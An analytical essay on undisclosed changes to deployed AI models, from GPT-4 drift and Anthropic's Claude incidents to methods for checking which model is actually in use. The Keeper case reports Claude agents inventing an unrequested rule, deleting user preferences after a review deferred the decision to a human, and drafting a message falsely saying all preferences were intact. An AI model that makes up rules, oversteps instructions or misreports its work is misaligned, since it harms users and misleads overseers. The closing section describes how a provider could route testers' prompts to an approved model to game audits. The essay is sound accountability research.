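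Chen and his colleagues then added an equal number of non-primes, so the criticism applies less to the new figures than to the original ones. On this fairer test, the March version scored 84.0%, which is better than guessing, and the June version scored 51.1%, which is about the same as guessing. Still, the change was at least partly in the model's behaviour. In March, asking GPT-4 to work step by step had raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. By June it made no difference, partly because the model had become less likely to follow that instruction.

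The result for code is easier to interpret, and it shows that a change in behaviour can do as much damage to some customers as a loss of ability. GPT-4 had started to put extra formatting around its programs. A person could delete this in a few seconds, but a business that fed the code straight into another program would have found that its product no longer worked.

OpenAI had announced the June version, so the update wasn't wholly silent, but the announcement concentrated on new features and didn't warn customers about these effects. Warning everyone would have been hard, since an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at a particular customer's task. Panin cites a 2024 study by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an update. Panin runs an AI computing company and wants businesses to stop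 renting models, so he has an interest in making updates look bad, but the studies he cites are independent of him.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user who reached the wrong server also tended to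 stay on it, so some users could have repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers. The remaining bug came from a compiler, software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and sometimes kept Claude from choosing the most likely next word. Since December 2024, a fix for a different problem had also been suppressing this bug without the engineers knowing. They removed that fix in August because they thought they no longer needed it.

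Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September it told users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation five days later, six weeks after the first bug appeared. For much of that time, Anthropic didn't understand the problem any better than its users did. Anthropic's tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations people were complaining about.

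Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Its account is convincing because it is specific and includes some embarrassing numbers. Users could confirm parts of it, such as the stray Thai characters. But they couldn't check whether the three bugs were the only causes, and they had to take the company's word about demand.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

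Complaints began again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic again identified three causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Start | What Anthropic changed | Its reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long waits made the app look frozen | 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared Claude's old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every later turn | Resuming a session would be faster and cheaper | 10 April |
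| 16 April | Told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | The new Opus 4.7 was too wordy | 20 April |

None of these changes affected the model's weights or the API, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A researcher testing the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* (2026) reproduces posts in which users accused Anthropic of cutting the reasoning effort without telling anyone. The accusation was at least partly unfair, because Anthropic had explained the change in a dialog box in the product. But people often close dialog boxes without reading them, and most users stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic added more notices.

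The length limit was closer to a silent update. Anthropic introduced it deliberately and, in its account, does not mention telling users at the time. It had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing any harm, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. This is a problem for any rule that requires companies to disclose "material" changes, since a company may not learn that a change was material until its customers complain.

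Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. As far as anyone can tell, that is true of the models, but it is less clearly true of the product. Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers but much shorter waits. Anthropic made the answers a little worse on purpose, though many users would accept that trade.

Some users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's account doesn't rule this out. It lists longer-lasting usage allowances among the benefits of medium effort, and a setting that uses less of a customer's allowance also uses less of Anthropic's computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

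The episode led to a lawsuit. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual, who alleges that Anthropic kept charging full price for a worse service. The complaint also objects to a separate change in March that made subscribers reach their limits sooner at busy times. According to Panin, a consolidated case called *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation* now covers the period from 4 March to 6 May and plans costing $20 to $200 a month. Panin describes all three Claude Code changes as intentional degradation, but one of them was a bug.

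Pascual's complaint relies partly on problems that Anthropic had acknowledged. The plaintiffs would have had less evidence if Anthropic had published nothing, which gives companies an unfortunate incentive to stay silent. Anthropic's published account may also help the company in court, because it records that Anthropic reversed each change and reset every subscriber's usage limits.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

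Both of those cases involved mistakes. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic planned to give some users worse answers and wrote this down in advance, but didn't intend to tell them when it happened.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards for several subjects. If a user asked for help with a cyberattack, the app switched to a weaker model and displayed a notice. If a user asked for help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines, Fable 5 itself would still answer, but it would give a worse answer without notifying the user.

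In the original passage, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or slightly modify its weights. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, according to the system card. Anthropic estimated that the final version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The routing bug of 2025 had started at 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests, so the share of traffic affected doesn't by itself explain what followed.

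Researchers were furious within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The app now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. The API blocks them by default and gives a reason.

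### The case for hiding it

Anthropic explained its thinking in the system card and in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Helping other developers build frontier models faster is risky, because their safeguards may be worse than Anthropic's.
2. If users can see a safeguard working, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through.
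3. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and will interfere with fewer innocent requests.
4. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely.
5. So it should hide the safeguard.

Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy would make things worse, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. The frontier would still advance, and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. Even if Howard is wrong, the risk is only a reason to restrict these requests, and Anthropic could do that openly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by hiding it.

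Hiding this safeguard would probably have worked badly against the people Anthropic was most worried about. People do probe visible safeguards, as spammers reword their emails until they get past a filter. But the system card had given rival laboratories reason to be suspicious of a hidden one, and they could give the same task to Fable 5 and an older Claude model and compare the results. A graduate student who set off the safeguard by accident would be much less likely to notice.

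Anthropic was probably right that a hidden safeguard could be narrower. When it made this one visible, it warned that more innocent requests might trigger the safeguard while it refined the detection. But a mistake does more harm when the user doesn't know about it. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request or try another company's model instead of possibly spending a week building on a bad answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% estimate, because affected users wouldn't have known they had anything to report.

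In Zeff's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect says the policy could have hindered companies that test models for safety and reliability. An evaluator who measured how well Fable 5 could design a training system might have published a score for the weakened version. Readers would then have underestimated what the model could do, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than overestimating it.

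The need for speed is also less persuasive in hindsight, because Anthropic announced a visible replacement within about a day, using the same kind of fallback it already had for cybersecurity and biology. It could presumably have launched with that replacement, though this would have caused more false alarms.

The argument also assumes, though Anthropic didn't say so, that hiding the safeguard would do little damage to users' trust. This was its weakest point, because users expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't. Once a company announces an exception that nobody can see, everyone who gets a bad answer has a reason to wonder whether the safeguard caused it, including users whose requests were among the 99.97% of traffic that it never touched. Anthropic conceded as much when it wrote that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place".

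### Can a practice be silent if the company published it?

The passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that Anthropic left it out of the main launch announcement. Customers who read only the announcement would not have known about it.

But Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a dated document about a named model, so it wasn't a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. It also wasn't strictly an update, because Fable 5 had the safeguard from its first day.

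The length of the document is also weak evidence of concealment. System cards are long because they report hundreds of tests, and critics would object if Anthropic cut them to ten pages. Anthropic could have left the paragraph out if it had wanted to keep the safeguard secret, and outsiders might never have noticed a change that affected three in 10,000 requests. Because it published the paragraph, critics found it within hours and forced a change within about a day, which is faster than most regulators work.

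But announcing a practice doesn't tell a person when it has affected her. Police forces use unmarked cars, and most drivers accept this because the police are open about it. A driver who is caught also gets a ticket, which she can contest. Anthropic disclosed its policy, but a researcher whose request Fable 5 had flagged would not have been told, and so would have had nothing to appeal. Users needed to know about the policy and also when it was applied to them.

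### Safety or competition?

There is decent evidence that Anthropic was worried about safety. Its risk report in February, four months before the launch, had described the danger of speeding up less careful developers. The safeguard was also fairly narrow. Anthropic aimed it at work on the largest models and said it shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. A company that only wanted to hurt its competitors might have made it broader.

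There is also evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic justified the safeguard partly by pointing out that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The revised system card has a section on "our competitive use safeguards". The launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, although that timing proves little by itself.

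A policy purely about safety might have exempted developers whose safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic was planning something similar in biology, where vetted researchers would get access to abilities that Fable 5 withholds from the public. It mentioned no such exemption when it explained the safeguard on frontier development. But an exemption would have required Anthropic to judge its rivals' safety, and they would hardly have trusted it to be fair.

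The safeguard most plausibly served both purposes. If Anthropic believes it is more careful than its rivals, it will see slowing them down as both a safety measure and good business. That belief may be correct, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check it. Ball thought the episode would strengthen the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

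### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, developers began accusing Claude of deliberately ruining their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano claimed Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

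The best-documented complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He said that Claude had secretly written rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. Freedom Bunker (2026) reviews the work logs he published. On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning said to keep every preference about looks unless it made the matching less accurate. Within about 90 minutes, Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone by default. Two days later, a reviewing agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway.

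Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. A member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes as well.

The logs also contain evidence against the charge of secrecy. A writer known as Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, found that Claude had told an engineer the fix dropped those preferences. A summary for the code's reviewers also mentioned this in one line. Kozloski replied that nobody had asked for the rule, and that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million lines of code a week.

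Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has set itself during a long task. He said Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own work.

For Keeper, this explanation fits the logs better than sabotage does. In them, one agent invents a rule and others treat it as settled, and it is hard to see how Anthropic would benefit from changing who a dating service matches. But overcaution can be a serious defect. Whatever the cause, Claude drafted a message in November to Keeper's head of machine learning that falsely said every preference was in place.

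Other accusations rest on weaker evidence. An artist called Astropulse compared two image models, one built with help from Claude and the other with help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the second produced clean ones after 4,000. Arbus objected that the comparison was unfair because the session with Neon had started from Claude's work. Even without that problem, one attempt with each assistant isn't enough to tell sabotage from an ordinary bad run.

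Kozloski had found the skin-tone rule by asking Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code. An AI model asked such a leading question may well describe an innocent mistake as sabotage. Claude's own answers are no more reliable. One user pressed it about Keeper until it wrote that this "was sabotage of that user, full stop", though it added that it couldn't confirm a motive. The software entrepreneur Drew Breunig pointed out that Claude nearly always apologises after a session goes badly, even if its original decision was right.

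The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 made this harder to dismiss. Arbus had to confirm, in the same post as his denial, that Anthropic had weakened some answers for two days in June. People were sharing screenshots of the original system card as proof that it was still doing so. According to Freedom Bunker, that version was still on Anthropic's website, with no note that the company had changed the policy.

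Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged using training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development. The company says that this doesn't affect ordinary programming, and that limiting what a model can do is different from secretly damaging someone's project. That distinction is fair, since a model that is bad at designing AI chips isn't lying to anyone. But when the limit is in the weights, there may be no point at which a safeguard switches on and triggers a notice. A researcher who gets a poor answer from Fable 5.2 could be seeing a deliberate limit, an overcautious rule or a mistake.

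Arbus asked Astropulse for his session IDs so that Anthropic could look into them. Guillaume Verdon, a technology founder and critic of AI regulation, wanted a third party to run tests instead. Session records would probably explain more about a particular failure, but Anthropic, the company accused of causing it, would be reading them.

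## Matching the tested model to the one in use

The kind of third party Verdon wanted would first have to find out which Claude it was testing. Anthropic and most of its rivals publish long reports on the safety of their models. But a customer can learn about the product from a report only if it covers the model answering her questions.

### Snapshots, aliases and chain of custody

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name the company can point at different snapshots over time. For example, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5, while "gpt-5" is an alias. A business that builds on an alias gets upgrades automatically, which is often what it wants. But the name can stay the same for years while the model behind it changes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in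 19 months.

Police who seize a bag of powder record everyone who handles it, so that a court can be sure the laboratory tested the same bag. This record is called a chain of custody. For AI, a chain of custody is evidence linking the model described in a safety evaluation to the model that users get. Without it, even an accurate evaluation may describe a different model from the one in use.

Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 98% of requests for instructions on self-harm, and a journalist later finds that it refuses only 80%. She can't tell whether the company's figure was wrong, her method was different, or the company has changed the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim like the 98% figure "unbound", meaning that it may be true of some system but nobody can work out which one.

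One example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and American state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. It is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to stop them, so anyone outside xAI would find it hard to check the fix.

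Auditors who test a model before its release have a similar problem. They may approve a model in May but be unable to confirm that the company released the same one in June or is still running it in December. A regulator in that position can either trust the company or retest on a fixed schedule, which wastes money if nothing has changed.

### What nine developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions about how nine developers identify, document and test their models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

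The total is less useful than the individual answers, because it also counts things like how many days' notice customers get before a developer retires a model. The table lists the answers relevant to chain of custody.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a date or version in model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
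| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 |

Most of these companies are evidently doing safety tests and publishing results. What is missing is the connection between the results and the product.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested, and it gets only partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released version. But for some dangerous capabilities, the card reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means some of the scores don't describe the model customers use.

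Outsiders have to trust the company even when it names a specific snapshot. An API usually returns the model's name with its answer, but the company supplies that name. Outsiders have no way to check that the weights, system prompt and safety filters behind the name match the ones in the evaluation.

Chatbot users know even less. None of the seven developers in the sample that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

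What a customer gets also depends on which company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September. A safety report on a model might not accurately describe what a particular customer was using.

The scorecard has limits. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't rescore the companies independently. The evidence came only from public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means Abraham and Bucknall found nothing public, even after searching for counterexamples. OpenAI may have a perfect internal record of which snapshot it tested. That would help a court that could order OpenAI to produce it, but not a researcher or a customer.

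### The GPT-5 example

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 reports how often several variants avoided unsafe answers in different categories. The card calls the main variants "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". An auditor who wants to repeat the tests through the API finds snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI didn't specify in the card which snapshots it had tested.

She also can't tell which usage policy applied to the tested model, because OpenAI writes one policy for its whole service and revises it separately. If she runs the tests anyway and compares the results, she has to consider whether OpenAI's ban on building competing products could apply to her.

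She could make a decent guess about the snapshot, since OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A guess is good enough for choosing a chatbot, but it is much weaker as evidence in a lawsuit, where OpenAI could reply that she had tested the wrong model.

OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier called a system fingerprint, a code that comes with each answer and is supposed to identify the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, settings and account. The most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of its answers. The alias "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different codes.

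This shows that the code can't confirm that nothing has changed. It doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because the code may change when OpenAI moves a request to different hardware, and OpenAI hasn't publicly documented exactly what the code means. OpenAI now marks the feature as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders don't have to wait for companies to disclose more, because a change in a model often shows up in its answers. The basic method has four steps:

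1. Choose a short prompt and keep it and all the settings fixed.
2. Send it many times and record how often each answer comes back.
3. Do the same again later.
4. Work out whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit". In March the model answers "apple" in 300 of 500 trials, or 60%. In April it does so in 250 of 500, or 50%. If the model hasn't changed, the best estimate of its true rate is the combined figure, 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such samples typically varies by chance, is

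√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.031.

The observed gap is 0.10, or about 3.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0015). If the model hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about 15 of every 10,000 comparisons.

For a single comparison, that is good evidence of a change. But a tester who monitors many models makes far more than one. Testing 189 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests for a particular model) every hour for 120 days takes 189 × 24 × 120 = 544,320 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.0015, the tester should expect about 800 false alarms even if no company changes anything.

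A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. To expect only one false alarm in 544,320 comparisons, the tester would need a z threshold of about 4.8. With 500 answers on each side, "apple" would then have to fall by about 15 percentage points to set off the alarm. Collecting more answers would make smaller changes detectable, but 500 an hour from each endpoint already comes to more than 270 million requests.

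### Tracking probabilities instead of answers

Along with an answer, some APIs can return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), expressed as logarithms. A tester who can see that "apple" had a probability of 60% doesn't need to run 500 trials to estimate it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes to a model behind an API. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together and they affect one another's calculations. The method averages repeated readings and measures how far the averages have moved. To judge whether a gap is more than chance, the researchers mix the old and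 new readings, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which here meant extra training on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, using it to check one endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer text answers and $332 for one that repeats 100 algebra questions. It was also more accurate than either of them.

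The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten companies for more than four months, although not every endpoint for the whole period. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual difference. This threshold is far stricter than the one in the fruit example and left 37 suspected changes instead of hundreds of false alarms.

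These changes are "suspected" because only the companies could confirm them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about some of the earlier changes. Two didn't reply. The other two said they couldn't share details, although one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts one of these models can compress it, change its software or swap it for another version, even though the weights in a downloaded copy don't change. The sample also explains part of the result, because OpenAI, xAI and Azure ran only 37 of the 189 endpoints and companies that host open models ran the rest. But the open-model hosts also had a higher rate, about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, against 0.3 for the other three companies. The second figure is based on only three changes, so the true difference could be much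 smaller or larger.

OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. One of them, a GPT-4o snapshot, returned 129 different system fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis a few months later. The periods don't overlap, but the two results suggest that OpenAI can vary its set-up a great deal without much effect on the model's answers.

The method's biggest weakness is that it needs the API to return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, according to a comparison in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold them, since researchers have used such data to work out hidden details of proprietary models.

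### What B3IT adds

Some of the same researchers later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

One method for detecting changes to a model relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At the lowest temperature, a model should always choose its most likely next token, so most prompts get the same first word every time. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation decide between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to get either of two answers starts getting only one.

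To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. In tests on altered open models, B3IT was nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking and cost about $2.20 per endpoint per year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 and was slightly less accurate.

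The researchers ran B3IT daily on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an announcement by Together AI, a hosting company, that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model. This is better confirmation than the earlier study had, but it covers one of the eight changes, and an obvious one.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs for 78%. They left out the more expensive models, so the survey gives little evidence about the most capable ones. Checks also cost more on models that reason before they answer, and B3IT may not work at all if the API hides the reasoning.

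### Hosts and resellers that swap models

A company that sells access to somebody else's model can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of catching this. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copies, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Another test could detect some compressed models, but failed when the substitute supplied only a fifth of the answers.

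Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, got better results by comparing each answer with 100 generated by a genuine copy of the model on their own computer. The method still missed most of the mildly compressed versions. It also can't check ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders don't have a genuine copy of either.

Testers can instead use the developer's official API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that compares which questions two endpoints can and can't answer correctly. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Such a comparison can show that a reseller isn't passing on OpenAI's model, but not that OpenAI's API serves the model described in OpenAI's system card.

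The problem with resellers has already affected research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official API isn't available. These services were used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints tested from three of the services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official API and about 37% through the unofficial ones. A safety study that used one of these services may have reported failings in another company's model as failings in Google's.

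### An alarm doesn't explain itself

Zhang and colleagues add that a failed check supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it, because a mismatch can have many causes. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a standard test indicated with certainty that a hosted Mistral model differed from the genuine one. They traced the result to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the difference mostly disappeared.

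*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also shift a model's answers through undocumented choices such as default system prompts and limits on repetition. A test has to allow for these, or it will flag honest companies as cheating.

Detecting a change in a model also doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous. Log-probability tracking can set off an alarm when a company installs new chips, even though the model may be as safe as before. Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose even those changes, because they can make research impossible to repeat. Scientists therefore have good reason to want these alarms, but a regulator who investigated every one would spend most of her time on hardware changes.

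Missing a real change is more worrying than raising a false alarm. If a company weakens the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, monitoring that relies on the prompt "x" won't detect it, because the filter never acts on "x" and the answer stays the same. For the same reason, this kind of monitoring would almost certainly have missed the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Safety monitoring needs prompts on dangerous subjects, which are the prompts most likely to get a tester's account closed.

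Cheap monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to look more closely. If an endpoint changes in the week after a safety evaluation, an auditor has reason to repeat the evaluation and ask the company what changed.

### Hashes and secure hardware

A stronger remedy is to give each version a name that nobody can reuse, such as a content hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different code, and the code reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, already identifies each version this way and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they examined, but Replicate's practice shows that the technique works in a commercial service.

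OpenAI could publish the hash of GPT-5's weights in the system card without revealing the weights. A customer would still have to take OpenAI's word that the model answering her had that hash. Secure hardware can help. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment as a protected area in which sensitive code can run. Phones use one for fingerprint recognition. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running.

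*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out how this could work for a public agency that uses AI to assess applications. Before the model starts, the chip calculates hashes of the weights, the prompt, the software and the important settings, then signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares them with a list of approved hashes that the agency published in advance. If someone has changed the prompt, the hashes won't match, so the verifier can detect the change without seeing the model.

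The same arrangement would work for safety evaluations. An auditor could test a model and record its hashes, and any customer's software could check for them later. This would also make up for a weakness in ordinary safety testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that such tests cover only known kinds of threat and can't verify whether a company fine-tuned a model as its contract required.

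Cai and colleagues found that with 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, secure hardware reduced a model's total output by about 3% and delayed the first word by about 16%. These slowdowns are modest, but the researchers ran a small model on a single chip. A frontier model runs across many chips, and Ristea and Mavroudis expect attestation at that scale to need a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. A purely mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would avoid the special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof even for a fairly small model.

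Attestation also requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a company that controls the whole attestation system could still cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Attestation is more promising when a company wants to prove which version it is running, for example to a hospital that will buy only the version an auditor has approved.

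And it proves only which model is running. A dangerous model with a valid attestation is still dangerous.

### What EU law requires when a model changes

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date, including their test results, and give it to regulators on request. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

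The law is much vaguer about which changes require a developer to do something new, since it leaves words like "material" and "substantial" largely undefined. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider when the modification uses roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. But that threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning, so it wouldn't cover a new system prompt or safety filter.

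Ansari identifies a related gap in the Act, whose threshold counts only the computing power used in training. A model can also become more capable if its developer lets it reason for longer before answering.

The documentation also goes mainly to regulators and businesses that build on the model. A developer could apparently change ChatGPT's or Claude's filters without telling users and still meet its duties under the Act.

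### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three specific triggers.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or its refusals change significantly | Repeat the safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set amount | Update the documentation |
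| Component | The company changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule or similar part | Record the change in a log by a deadline |

The component trigger looks the most practical, because the company always knows when it has changed a system prompt and doesn't have to judge whether the change matters. It would have covered the 100-word limit that Anthropic gave Claude Code in April 2026, and users who noticed worse answers that week could have found a likely cause in the log.

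The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has settled, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. If a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests falls from 99% to 98%, it gives twice as many dangerous answers, but a rule that ignored changes of less than two percentage points would miss this. A drift trigger also has to ignore ordinary variation between servers, or companies will have to rewrite their documentation every week.

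### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Companies will object that all this is expensive. The objection is weak for a log, since any competent engineering team already records what it changes and when, but stronger for safety evaluations, which can take weeks. If every improvement to a filter required a new evaluation, a company might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the work. The law could let companies install urgent fixes immediately and do the tests and paperwork afterwards.

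Disclosure can also help attackers. A hacker who reads a log entry about a new cyberattack filter learns that old tricks may be worth trying again. But the entry can be brief, and the company can publish a hash of the new system prompt instead of the text. Nobody could read the prompt from the hash. If a court later ordered the company to produce the prompt, though, the court could check whether it was the one in use on the day of the accident. This would help someone like Dana, who otherwise has to rely on the company's account of what it was running.

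The hardest objection to answer is that a company could game the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI company could similarly recognise a tester's prompts and send them to the approved model, while sending everyone else's to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be a big risk, because being caught would hurt the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter OpenAI or Google, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous reseller.

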